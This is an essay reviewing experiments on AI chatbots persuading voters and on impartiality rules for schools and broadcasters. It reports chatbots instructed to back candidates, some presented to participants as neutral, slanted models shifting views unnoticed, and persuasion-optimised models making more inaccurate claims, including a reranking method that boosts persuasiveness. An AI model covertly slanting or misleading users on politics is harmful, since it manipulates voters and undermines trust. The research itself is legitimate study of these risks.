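Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Participants chose the policy or personal quality that mattered most to their vote and explained why. They also placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). A chatbot instructed to back one of the two candidates, chosen at random, then talked with them for three rounds, or about eight minutes.

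Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris after talking with the pro-Harris chatbot, and likely Harris voters moved 2.3 points toward Trump after talking with the pro-Trump one. Conversations about policy had about twice the effect of conversations about a candidate's character. A few people also changed their planned vote, which raised Harris's share by about 2 points among everyone who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot and Trump's share by 1.4 points among everyone who talked with the pro-Trump one.

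Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments on the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland and on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs. The table shows how far apart people's views were after they talked with opposing chatbots, adjusted for their initial views.

| Choice | Gap between opposing chatbots | Gap when chatbots avoided facts |
|---|---|---|
| Harris or Trump, United States | 2.9 points | Not tested |
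| Carney or Poilievre, Canada | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Trzaskowski or Nawrocki, Poland | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Legal psychedelics, people without strong views | 22.7 points | Not tested |

The gaps in Canada and Poland were 10 points because each chatbot moved people about 5 points on average, in opposite directions.

The gaps were widest where people probably had the least settled views. Americans had been forming opinions about Trump for years, while few people in Massachusetts had probably thought much about legal psychedelics. But the last row covers only 193 people and leaves out everyone who started below 20 or above 80 on the scale. Canada and Poland differ from the United States in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence.

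Without facts, the chatbots lost 59% of their effect in Canada and 78% in Poland. One of these chatbots compared the Canadian economy to a ship in turbulent waters and Mark Carney to its captain. In Poland, the chatbot that backed Karol Nawrocki without facts even moved his own supporters about 3 points toward his opponent. The instructions ruled out reasoned argument as well as facts, so the experiment doesn't show which omission weakened the chatbots. It suggests that chatbots depend on content more than the Spanish-language radio advertisement for Obama did. The speaker in that advertisement could present himself as one of the listeners, which a chatbot can't honestly do.

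Nature Asia (2025) reports that chatbots backing right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. An AI model scored the accuracy of the American chatbots' statements from 0 to 100. It gave 44 to a message that presented climate plans from Harris's 2020 campaign as current, and 20 to one that praised Trump's education policy with the story of a Las Vegas mother and her son's school voucher. A political lean in the scoring model could explain part of the difference between the two sides, although Lin and colleagues also checked its ratings. If the difference is real, a newcomer who asks an assistant for the best case for each party may get a less reliable case for the right-wing party.

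### Why some chatbots persuade better

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) investigated what makes a chatbot persuasive. In three experiments with British adults, they tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses. The average conversation lasted nine minutes.

Chatbots were most persuasive when the researchers told them to give plenty of facts and evidence. Chatbots given this instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for those told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the user's moral values did worse than this simpler instruction, and so did deep canvassing, a technique in which campaigners listen and swap personal stories. Tailoring the arguments to the user added less than half a point on average.

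Training also affected how persuasive the chatbots were. Two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, the second model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. This made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading AI company's help.

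The chatbots became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across the experiments. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of about 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

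The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded anyone. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The chatbots probably made more mistakes because they were trying to say more. So an honest chatbot might persuade just as well if it can find enough true claims to support its side.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments in which chatbots and skilled people argued by text for ten British policies. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points, and professional canvassers moved them 6.9. The AI models beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9.

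The AI models' advantage over the debaters appears to come mainly from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at a human pace, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

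People were poor at judging those claims. Those who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated with feeling that they had learned a lot as true claims were. Asking new voters whether an assistant taught them something is therefore a poor way to test whether it gave them accurate information.

In the 2025 experiments, conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Linegar and colleagues, by contrast, found that articles worked about as well as a chatbot against election rumours. Length may explain the difference, since 200 words hold far fewer facts than a nine-minute conversation.

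### How long the effects lasted

Several teams contacted their participants again. One of them, Chen, Kalla and colleagues, had tested a chatbot that argued for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, 2025).

| Experiment | Time until follow-up | Share of the immediate effect that remained |
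|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, United States | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, Britain | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | More than a month | 26% to 34% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, Britain | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The range for Lin and colleagues comes from two methods. Their planned analysis tested whether the people who changed most during the conversation were still the furthest from their starting point a month later, and gave 34%. That method can also pick up people who were changing their minds anyway. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups directly avoids this problem and gives 26%, which is less than one point on the scale and too small to distinguish from zero in this sample.

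In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues reached some participants again in September 2026. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a range of uncertainty from 0.4 to 3.3, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero. One conversation with an AI can therefore still have a small effect after most of a year.

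The effect on a newcomer might fade even faster. Under the updating formula, with the starting precisions used earlier (0.5 for a newcomer and 20 for a settled voter), one signal moves the newcomer 14 times as far. After ten more signals of the same precision, the newcomer keeps 13% of the original effect and the settled voter keeps 68%, but the newcomer's remaining shift is almost three times as large as the settled voter's. A study that reports only the percentage remaining could therefore make newcomers look less affected than settled voters when they are more affected.

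Repeated conversations could offset the fading. Suppose, for illustration, that each conversation moves someone 3 points and half of the accumulated shift fades every month. A person who has one conversation a month will eventually be 3 points from her starting view just before each conversation and 6 points just after. This assumes that the tenth conversation moves her as much as the first, which none of these experiments tested. People may tire of the same arguments, or they may trust the assistant more each time.

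### Slants that users may not notice

Lin and colleagues report that they told participants in their American experiment that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and disclosed its instructions only afterwards. Nature Asia (2025), by contrast, says that participants in the team's experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. People can be on guard when they know a chatbot is campaigning, but the American results may show what happens when they trust one that has secretly taken a side.

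In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Americans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them that it might be slanted. In one task, participants used it to learn about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. About 81% began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion. This is much closer than a debate about Trump to how a new voter might use an assistant.

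People moved toward the model's side, often against their own party's usual position. One Republican asked the conservative version about multifamily zoning, which allows buildings with several homes. The participant liked the idea because it would help people who can't afford to buy. The model conceded this point, then raised overcrowding, traffic and falling property values, and did so again after the participant's next message. The model never told the participant what to think, but by the end the participant had gone from agreeing with such zoning to strongly disagreeing.

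In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing spare money among schools, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut the schools' share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal version raised the schools' share by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. All the versions used similar persuasive techniques but stressed different things, such as safety or fairness.

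Only 54% of the people who used a slanted version said afterwards that it was biased, and their views had shifted about as much as those of the people who didn't. This is weak evidence that noticing a slant doesn't protect people from it, because the groups were small and some people may have noticed the slant only after changing their minds.

Even the neutral version moved both Democrats and Republicans toward supporting multifamily zoning and the Lacey Act, a law against wildlife trafficking, although the researchers had expected the parties to divide. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people had no signals from party leaders to follow on such little-known subjects. An accurate explanation of a policy may also make it sound reasonable. Many more subjects are unfamiliar to a new voter than to an experienced one, so a company can't assume that a neutral answer will leave her opinions unchanged.

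The sizes of these effects are a poor guide to the influence of today's assistants. The researchers told the slanted versions which side to favour, even on specific topics, whereas audits of assistants in ordinary use find less consistent leans. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old.

An assistant that helps with writing can influence people who never ask it about politics. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one answer, and this changed what they wrote and what they said they believed in a survey afterwards. According to *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), which reviews such research, paragraph-long suggestions influence opinions more than shorter ones.

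This matters for students, most of whom now use AI for schoolwork. A student who accepts three suggested paragraphs against rent control has presented the argument as her own, and she may come to believe it because that is easier than disowning it. Gerber and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why voters who registered with a party came to identify with it. But the writing experiment measured opinions soon after participants wrote, and its subject had no obvious partisan divide.

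Writing help can also change what other people think the writer believes. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes five studies in which 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and 11,091 others judged them without knowing which had AI help. The help distorted how readers saw the writers and their opinions. If a young person's friends respond to the views they think she holds, an assistant that helps her write could affect her political friendships.

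### Who moved most

If people with weak views are easier to persuade, newcomers to politics should have changed their views more than other participants in these experiments. The results only partly support this, and few participants had no political attachments.

Fisher and colleagues recruited only Democrats and Republicans. Of the 2,306 Americans in Lin and colleagues' experiment, 369 were independents, who may still lean toward a party, and the main analysis sorted even them into likely Harris voters and likely Trump voters. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that independents would have had to move almost twice as far as partisans for the experiment to detect the difference reliably.

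Evidence on political knowledge is mixed. Fisher and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the participants who had known nothing about the subject beforehand. They estimated how much a slanted version, compared with the neutral one, multiplied the odds of a larger shift in its direction. On subjects that liberals usually support, the conservative version multiplied these odds by 4.2 among all Democrats and 5.5 among Democrats new to the subject. Among Republicans, the figures were 4.1 and 3.8. Newcomers therefore moved about as far as participants overall, but there were only about 25 to 40 of them for each version and party, so the study could have missed a large difference. The newcomers were also Democrats or Republicans, and their party may have given them a general outlook to judge the subject by.

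In the 2026 experiments, AI was more persuasive than humans by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. This suggests that less informed people are more open to AI in particular. Because the figures are relative to human persuaders, they don't show how far either group moved in total.

Of the traits Lin and colleagues used to predict how far Polish participants would move, age was the most important, and older people moved less. Both the impressionable-years view and the exposure account predict this, the latter because older Poles have lived through more elections. In Canada, the best predictor was trust in AI, and people who trusted it more moved further. An 18-year-old who has relied on an assistant for years of homework might therefore be easier to influence for a reason unrelated to politics. Lin and colleagues looked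 for these patterns after seeing the main results, so other researchers need to confirm them.

This research provides little evidence about immigrants. Fisher and colleagues accepted only US citizens who were proficient in English, and the 2025 British experiments required fluent English. In Canada, Lin and colleagues included ethnicity among their possible predictors, but not country of birth or years of residence. A 45-year-old who arrived in Canada last year may have weak views about its parties and strong views about the economy, and these experiments can't show which would matter more.

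People who disagreed at the start often moved furthest. In the 2025 British experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points for everyone and 15.2 for people who had opposed the chatbot's position. In Massachusetts, strong opponents of legal psychedelics moved 14.8 points toward legalization, compared with a control group. If the chatbots arguing for and against legalization were equally effective on people with middling views, each moved them by about 11 points.

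Larger shifts among opponents are compatible with the idea that weak views are easier to move. Under the updating formula, a message moves people by a fraction of the distance between their view and the message. Opponents start further away, so they can move further even if they are more certain, while people who already agree have little room to move. A proper test would compare people who start at the same point on the scale but differ in how certain they are. If weak views are easier to move, someone who answers 50 because she has never thought about the issue should move further than someone who answers 50 after weighing both sides for years.

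### People who choose to listen

The researchers in these experiments paid the participants and decided whom they talked to and about what. Chen and colleagues argue that this skips the harder half of persuasion. People must receive a message before they can accept it, and campaigns spend heavily on reaching them.

Once people were listening, Chen and colleagues' chatbot was about as persuasive as a teacher's three-minute video on immigration. In a second experiment, on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, it was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. Two differences may explain why it did less well than the AI that beat expert debaters. In the second experiment, the chatbot typically wrote about 280 words in a whole conversation, while the AI that beat the debaters wrote more than that in an average reply. Chen and colleagues had also told their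 chatbot to build rapport and listen, an approach related to the deep canvassing that worked poorly in the British tests.

Including the cost of reaching people, they estimate that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 per voter persuaded by chatbot and $100 per voter persuaded by traditional methods. Even so, they don't consider chatbots a substantial threat for now, because campaigns can easily buy more advertising but can't easily get millions of people to talk politics with one.

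This is less of an obstacle for general-purpose assistants, since more than a billion people already use AI. A company whose assistant leaned would not have to pay anyone to listen, but it would reach only people who asked about politics or used it for something related. Pew found that 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information on the 2026 midterms. If all of them moved 3.9 points in the same direction, the average shift among all adults would be about 0.3 points. That could decide a close election, but the people who ask are mostly interested in politics already and may have firmer views than those who don't.

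People seem willing to keep talking to a chatbot once they start. Participants in the 2025 British experiments could stop after two exchanges and still receive full payment, but on average they continued for seven. Someone who asks an assistant a question because she wants the answer may pay closer attention than a paid participant, or she may stop reading after two lines. To find out, researchers would have to vary the slant of an assistant that people already use, and they would need informed consent to do it ethically.

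### Liking a candidate without joining a party

Most of these experiments measured opinions on policies or candidates. Lin and colleagues also asked how warmly people felt toward the parties or their voters, which comes closer to party identification.

In the United States, the chatbots changed preferences between the candidates but not feelings about the parties. On a scale from 0 to 100, the two groups' feelings toward Democrats differed by less than 0.01 points, with a margin of error of about 1 point. The result for Republicans was similar. McCain's radio advertisement had likewise made Mexican immigrants like him without drawing them to his party.

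Feelings did change in the other two countries. Canadians who talked with the chatbot backing Pierre Poilievre felt 3.9 points warmer toward his Conservative Party than those who talked with the one backing Carney, and the effect was larger among people who had felt cooler toward the Conservatives at the start. Carney's chatbot had a smaller effect, 2.2 points, on feelings toward the Liberals. In Poland, talking with a chatbot made people feel about 5 points warmer toward supporters of the candidate it backed.

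The Polish result is the most interesting for the group-belonging account, because a conversation mostly about policy apparently made participants like a candidate's supporters more. Perhaps hearing good reasons to vote for a candidate makes people think better of those who do. But Lin and colleagues measured these feelings within minutes of the conversation, and feeling warmer toward a party's voters falls far short of becoming one.

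## Impartiality rules for schools and broadcasters

A school in England fails in a legal duty if a teacher urges a class to vote Labour. Parents are free to urge their children to do so, even though party loyalty is the political trait that parents pass on most reliably. Lawmakers have therefore not based restrictions on influence alone.

One reason to exempt parents from impartiality rules is that enforcing them would mean policing conversations at home. Parents also disagree with one another, so their influence on a generation partly cancels out, while a national curriculum or a dominant broadcaster can push everyone the same way. Limits on schools also protect parents' freedom. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, states must respect parents' right to have their children taught in line with the parents' convictions. In 1976 the European Court of Human Rights let Denmark keep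 compulsory sex education that some parents opposed, but held that a state may not use its schools to indoctrinate.

An AI assistant can reach as many people as a national curriculum, but people choose to ask it questions, as they would a well-read friend. Whether it should follow impartiality rules like those for schools and broadcasters depends on why those rules exist.

### Classrooms in Germany and England

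In the 1970s, conservative and left-wing specialists in German civic education disagreed bitterly about what schools should teach. The civic education agency of the state of Baden-Württemberg brought them together at Beutelsbach in 1976. Reinhardt (2016), in *The Beutelsbach Consensus*, explains that they agreed on how to conduct civics lessons but not on the lessons' goals. Under the agreement, teachers must not overwhelm pupils by catching them off guard and planting an opinion before they can form their own. They must present as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics. They must also equip pupils to analyse a political situation and their own interests, and to look for ways to influence that situation.

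Suppose a 16-year-old asks in class whether the government should raise the tax on petrol to slow climate change. Under the Beutelsbach Consensus, the teacher can't open with photographs of flooded villages and then ask who is against the tax. She has to present the case for and against it. If a pupil lives in a village with no bus, she should also help him work out what the tax would cost his family and how he could oppose it. Later educators found this last principle too self-centred, and under the version now in use, pupils should also consider their shared responsibility for society and the other people affected, such as those who live on flood plains.

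The Beutelsbach Consensus is less clear when politicians dispute something scholars agree on. Climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, but politicians from the far-right AfD have disputed it. A teacher could reasonably wonder whether that makes the cause of warming controversial.

English law deals with this more directly, largely because of one court case. Sections 406 and 407 of the *Education Act 1996* require local authorities, governing bodies and head teachers to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in teaching and to take reasonable steps to give pupils "a balanced presentation of opposing views" on political issues. In 2007 the government sent *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's film about climate change, to every state secondary school in England. Stuart Dimmock, a father and school governor, went to court to stop the distribution, and his lawyer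 argued that balance required equal time for the opposing view.

In *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education & Skills*, Burton (2007) held that "balanced" means "nothing more than fair and dispassionate", so a teacher can mention a weak theory only briefly. Schools may also show a one-sided film, because presenting a view is different from promoting it. But Burton found nine places where the climate film in this case departed from the scientific consensus. For example, it implied that the sea could soon rise by seven metres, which would take millennia. The government rewrote the teachers' notes to correct all nine, and Burton concluded that the government would have broken the law without this change.

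The Department for Education's *Political impartiality in schools*, last updated in 2025, treats climate science as non-political but what to do about climate change as a potentially political issue. A teacher in England can therefore state as fact that burning petrol warms the climate. When the class discusses raising petrol tax, she should offer at least two significantly different views, so a choice between a large increase and a small one would not be enough. She can correct factual mistakes on either side but shouldn't lead the class to a single conclusion.

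### Which questions to treat as open

In 2008, Michael Hand, a British philosopher of education, proposed a general test that he calls the epistemic criterion. *When to teach for belief* (Tillson, 2017) gives a rough version, under which teachers should teach a claim as true if it is known to be true and as false if known to be false. If neither is known but the claim has enough support to be a live possibility, they should explain it without trying to persuade anyone.

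Hand applies this criterion to moral claims as well as scientific ones. In *Some topics are not open to debate*, published in Tes, he complains that classroom materials recommend giving conflicting views equal weight without addressing which subjects deserve it, and that teachers therefore treat even bullying as controversial. He has kept defending the criterion, most recently in *Revisited* (2025), which surveys the objections to it.

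Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who study civics teaching in the United States, prefer a "politically authentic" criterion. Under it, teachers should treat a policy question as open if people are contesting it in elections, courts, legislatures or political movements.

The two sides are closer than they may sound. Hess told the education magazine Kappan that the existence and human causes of climate change are settled empirical questions, and that having students debate them would be "highly problematic." What to do about climate change is an open policy question. Both criteria would therefore let a teacher state the science as fact and leave open whether to tax petrol.

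The two criteria can give different answers on moral questions that reason may have settled but politicians have not. If a party began campaigning to take the vote away from naturalized citizens, the politically authentic criterion, applied strictly, would make this an open question. A pupil whose mother became a citizen last month would then have to hear a balanced discussion of whether her mother should vote. Hand could reject the proposal as contrary to reason. But his criterion requires somebody to decide what reason has settled, and people who are sure of their politics tend to count many questions as settled.

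English guidance for schools treats some principles, such as free speech and opposition to racism, as shared and not political. It also counts a question as political when the main parties agree but the public doesn't, so a freeze on petrol tax could remain a political issue in the classroom even if the parties agreed on it.

Tillson thinks Hand's main arguments for the criterion fail and would apply it only to "momentous" claims, meaning those where a false belief does serious harm. A claim about the deadline for registering to vote would surely qualify. Others would let public schools teach as true only what politically reasonable citizens can accept. In *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, Tillson (2023) replies that this restriction either has absurd consequences or undermines itself.

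### Whether teachers should say what they think

Teachers in England aren't banned outright from answering when pupils ask for their political opinions. But the Department for Education advises them not to share those opinions unless they are confident that doing so won't amount to promoting them, because pupils respect and trust teachers and so give their opinions extra weight.

Hess and McAvoy studied 35 teachers and 1,001 students from 2005 to 2009, according to UW-Madison's *Politics In The Classroom*. They found no evidence that students adopted the political views their teachers disclosed, and discussions were equally good whether or not teachers disclosed them. Students objected only when teachers pressed their views on them. However, poorer students were more likely to misunderstand what a teacher thought, and some evidence suggested that they took less part in discussion when teachers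 disclosed their views.

These students were 17 and 18, and Hess suspects that younger ones would react differently. The researchers did not randomly assign teachers to share or withhold their views, so those who shared may have been the ones who could do it without swaying anyone. The chatbot experiments did use random assignment, and chatbots that argued for a side clearly changed opinions. But those chatbots were pressing a view, which is what Hess's students disliked.

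Reinhardt's advice depends on the class. If pupils already disagree, the teacher only needs to moderate. If they all agree, she should introduce other views. If they are bored and have nothing to say, she may need to provoke them with an opinion, real or invented, and explain afterwards why she did it. Reinhardt gives the teacher the most freedom with this last group, which is also the closest to people who have no political views yet. But the advice assumes the teacher will still be there to explain. Someone who asks an assistant one question may read the provocation and never see the explanation.

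Hand's distinction between sharing a view and teaching it as true depends on what the teacher intends. Tillson objects that two teachers could then behave identically and only one would be doing wrong. He looks instead for visible differences, such as which answers a teacher marks as incorrect. His objection is stronger for assistants, since people disagree about whether a language model has intentions. Warnick and Smith find the choice between directing pupils and staying neutral too restrictive, and defend a softer kind of direction.

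One American school went further and set out to give students a party identity. *Should Teachers Help Students Develop Partisan Identities?* (Hess and McAvoy, 2014) describes a government course at "Adams High", where students debated current issues for two to three weeks and then held a Declaration Day. Each student pinned a card to a political spectrum on the library wall, stating their views and declaring as a Democrat, Republican or Independent. They then spent weeks researching and writing bills for a mock legislature, which debated the most successful ones. At the end, about 30% of students moved their cards, often toward the middle.

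The Connecticut letter showed that prompting people to register with a party can strengthen their attachment to it, so declaring a party in front of classmates probably does something similar. Hess and McAvoy leave open whether schools should ask students to do this. Partisans take part in politics more, and students at Adams learned to disagree politely. But a public school that encourages party identity takes a position on whether partisanship is good, and students could reasonably want to decide that for themselves.

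### Due impartiality and the fairness doctrine

The Communications Act 2003 requires British television and radio services to present news with due impartiality. National services must also be impartial on political controversies and current public policy. Ofcom, the media regulator, defines impartiality in its Broadcasting Code as not favouring one side, and "due" as appropriate to the subject and the kind of programme. The Code does not require equal time for every view. A documentary could argue for a petrol tax if the broadcaster represented other views adequately in the same programme or across the series. Presenters of non-news programmes can give opinions, but they must not use their regular appearances to promote those opinions in a way that compromises impartiality.

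Balancing views across a series makes sense for a channel with regular viewers. It would not work for an assistant that argued for the tax with half its users and against it with the other half, because each user would hear only one side even though the answers balanced overall.

The United States had a comparable rule, the fairness doctrine, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set out in 1949. Stations had to cover controversial issues of public importance and give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity to be heard, though not equal time. *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) concerned a Pennsylvania station that had aired an attack on a journalist, Fred Cook, and refused him free time to reply. The Supreme Court sided with the FCC because far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies. Five years later it struck down a Florida law that gave election candidates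 a similar right of reply in newspapers, although its opinion discussed at length how few cities still had competing papers.

By 1985 the FCC had concluded that cable and new stations had ended the scarcity of broadcast outlets used to justify the fairness doctrine. It also thought the doctrine discouraged the debate it was meant to promote. A station that ran a documentary in favour of a petrol tax would have to give opponents airtime, and the easiest way to comply was not to run the documentary. The FCC abandoned the doctrine in 1987, after President Reagan vetoed a bill that would have made it law. News and talk formats then spread quickly on American radio, as the economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa documented in 1997. This fits the FCC's argument, but AM stations were also losing their music listeners to FM and needed something else to broadcast.

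English schools may face a similar problem. *DfE issues detailed guidance on political impartiality in schools* quotes a critic who predicted that the 2022 guidance would make teachers avoid climate change, racism and the legacy of empire. An assistant can also comply with a balance rule by refusing to answer, which would not help a new citizen decide how to vote.

### False balance

False balance means presenting a settled factual matter as if the evidence were evenly divided. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied a sample of articles on global warming from four leading American newspapers, published from 1988 to 2002. Reporters had misinformed their readers by following an ordinary rule of fair journalism. In 53% of the sampled articles, they gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that natural changes alone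 explain it.

Quoting one expert from each side can mislead people even when they know how many experts hold each view. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler showed participants how many experts agreed and disagreed on various questions. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those participants saw less difference between questions on which nearly all the experts agreed and questions that divided them. So if an assistant gives climate scientists and sceptics a paragraph each, adding that almost all scientists agree may not correct the impression that they are divided.

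The philosopher Emily Robertson distinguishes disputes among experts from disputes in which experts agree but much of the public disagrees with them, according to a summary on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog. False balance is most tempting in the second kind, because saying there is no controversy would also be inaccurate. A newcomer may need to know both that humans are warming the climate and that some politicians say otherwise.

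British broadcasting rules don't require false balance. In 2017 Nigel Lawson, a former Conservative chancellor, said on BBC radio that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade. The presenter did not correct him, and Ofcom later ruled that the programme had broken the Broadcasting Code.

The Dimmock case shows the opposite mistake. David Miliband, then environment secretary, declared the debate over climate science "well and truly over" and singled out the film's evidence from Mount Kilimanjaro. Burton accepted that the central science was sound, but he counted Kilimanjaro among the nine errors because scientists could not establish that human-caused warming was the main reason the mountain was losing its snow. An assistant answering a question about petrol tax could likewise be right about the cause of warming but exaggerate how much one tax would slow it.

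An account can be unfair even if every fact in it is true. A teacher quoted in Tes' *Political neutrality guidance* points out that people can arrange facts about Israel and Palestine into very different stories about who the victim is.

### Whether the reasons apply to assistants

Pupils are a captive audience because the law requires them to attend school. The 45-year-old new citizen can close an assistant, try another one or read a newspaper. But these options protect her less if she can't tell that an answer is slanted, and many people in Fisher and colleagues' experiment did not call their slanted chatbot biased. A teenager whose school tells the class to use a particular assistant is a captive audience for it, and the school's legal duties should cover that assistant.

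Public funding cannot be the only reason for England's political impartiality rules for schools, because they also cover private schools. Lichten (2018), in *Religion and politics*, notes that the Monster Raving Loony Party, a satirical British party, could not run a school even if it paid all the costs. Lichten, who writes for a secularist campaign group, asks why religious bodies can. Public funding would matter for an assistant that a government provided to new citizens, because people who vote against the government would be paying for it too.

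Scarcity in the *Red Lion* sense doesn't apply to assistants, since one company's assistant doesn't use up a frequency that another needs. But a few companies supply most of the assistants people use, and if their models lean the same way, switching will not help much. American courts did not accept this argument about concentration for newspapers. Britain, however, has kept its due impartiality rules for television and radio long after channels stopped being scarce, so scarcity can't be the only reason for such rules.

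Of the reasons for holding teachers and broadcasters to impartiality rules, authority applies best to AI assistants. Pupils give a teacher's opinion extra weight because they assume she knows more than they do, and someone new to a country's politics is in much the same position with an assistant. Fewer than half of the chatbot users in the Reuters Institute's survey trusted news from chatbots, so an assistant's authority is probably weaker than a good teacher's. That authority is legitimate on matters of fact, and an assistant should simply state the voter registration deadline, for example. But factual knowledge gives it no special standing on political questions such as who should pay for cutting emissions.

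The clearest difference between a teenager and a new citizen is that the teenager's judgement is immature. Maintained schools in England must forbid partisan political activity by pupils under 12, and the Department for Education advises simpler, more factual teaching for younger children. A new citizen of 45 may know little about the parties, but she has judged employers, landlords and perhaps several governments. She needs information, and treating her like a child would be insulting. *Freedom in the Classroom*, published by the American Association of University Professors, makes a similar argument about university students. It says that instructors can assert a view based on their research without indoctrinating students, but that they indoctrinate when they teach propositions as dogmatically true.

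It is less clear how impartiality rules should treat 16-year-olds. Tes' *Politics and democracy lessons are ‘first casualty’ in stretched schools* (2026) reports that the United Kingdom is preparing to let them vote in all elections, and that witnesses told MPs the teaching of politics was not good enough. If 16-year-olds are trusted to vote, it would be odd not to trust them to hear political arguments. They may well ask an assistant about the parties if schools don't have time to explain them.

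The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave another reason for care with children in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). He argued that some rights belong to the adult a child will become, and that other people must hold them in trust until then. A child can't yet use the right to choose her own religion or politics, but her parents and teachers can violate it now by closing off the choice. The philosopher Claudia Mills objected that every upbringing closes some futures, since a child who spends her weekends at Mass or party meetings can't spend them on something else. Feinberg's argument still applies to deliberate attempts to make a child unable to choose.

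A single slanted answer about petrol tax would not close off a child's future political choices. Even after a conversation with a highly persuasive AI, most of the effect fades within a year. An assistant that a child used from the age of nine and that always left out the same party's arguments would be more likely to do so. An adult who has just become a citizen may narrow her own choices, and nobody else is responsible for keeping them open if she asks for the best case for one party.

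### Whether neutrality favours the status quo

Critics of neutrality argue that it favours the status quo. If an assistant gives equally good arguments for raising petrol tax and for leaving it alone, and the reader can't decide, the tax stays where it is. The range of views that counts as balanced also tends to come from existing parties. Hess and McAvoy raise this objection to Adams High, where students might have founded a Green or Libertarian party but had to choose between Democrats, Republicans and independence. Guidance for English schools treats withdrawing funding from the police as a partisan view, while current funding levels rarely need defending in class.

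The people who write impartiality rules have political views of their own. In October 2026 Laura Trott, the Conservatives' education spokeswoman, proposed adding political impartiality to the standards for teachers and having inspectors check it. According to Greensheets' *Trott tells Conservative conference that some teachers ‘brainwash’ pupils* (2026), she gave lessons about white privilege and favourable headlines about migration as examples of activism. A Labour minister might have chosen different examples.

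Defenders of balance can reply that silence favours the status quo more. Someone who has never heard the case for a higher petrol tax won't ask for one, and a fair account has to include it. The Beutelsbach Consensus goes further, since its last principle is that teachers should help pupils change a situation that doesn't suit them. Balance also leaves room for schools to promote some values. English schools must actively promote democracy and individual liberty, and Hendrik Cremer of the German Institute for Human Rights, interviewed for Deutscher Bildungsserver's *Das parteipolitische Neutralitätsgebot in der Schule*, discusses why schools can't be neutral about values.

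This reply answers the charge that balance protects existing policy only if the account includes serious proposals that no large party supports. Even then, balanced answers can have uneven effects. The neutral chatbot in Fisher and colleagues' experiment still moved people toward some unfamiliar policies, and any answer that informs people will help some causes more than others. Dropping neutrality would not remove that problem, because someone would have to choose which way an assistant should lean, and the new citizen would have no vote on that choice.

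## Which neutrality rules for assistants the evidence supports

Neutrality means not favouring any side of a contested question, and an assistant can be neutral in aim, in procedure or in effect. Suppose an 18-year-old asks about a party's plan to raise state pensions. Her assistant is neutral in aim if the company behind it isn't trying to help or hurt the party. It is neutral in procedure if it treats the plan as it would a rival party's, with equal care over costs, benefits and sources. It is neutral in effect if its answers don't change support for the party.

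Neutrality of effect can conflict with honesty. Suppose workers would pay for the pensions through a higher payroll tax, and the answer mentions this. Thousands of young workers ask the same question, and some of them turn against the party. The party loses votes even though the company treated every party alike and didn't intend this result. To prevent it, the assistant would have to leave out the tax or present an equally damaging fact about the rival, even if it had to invent one.

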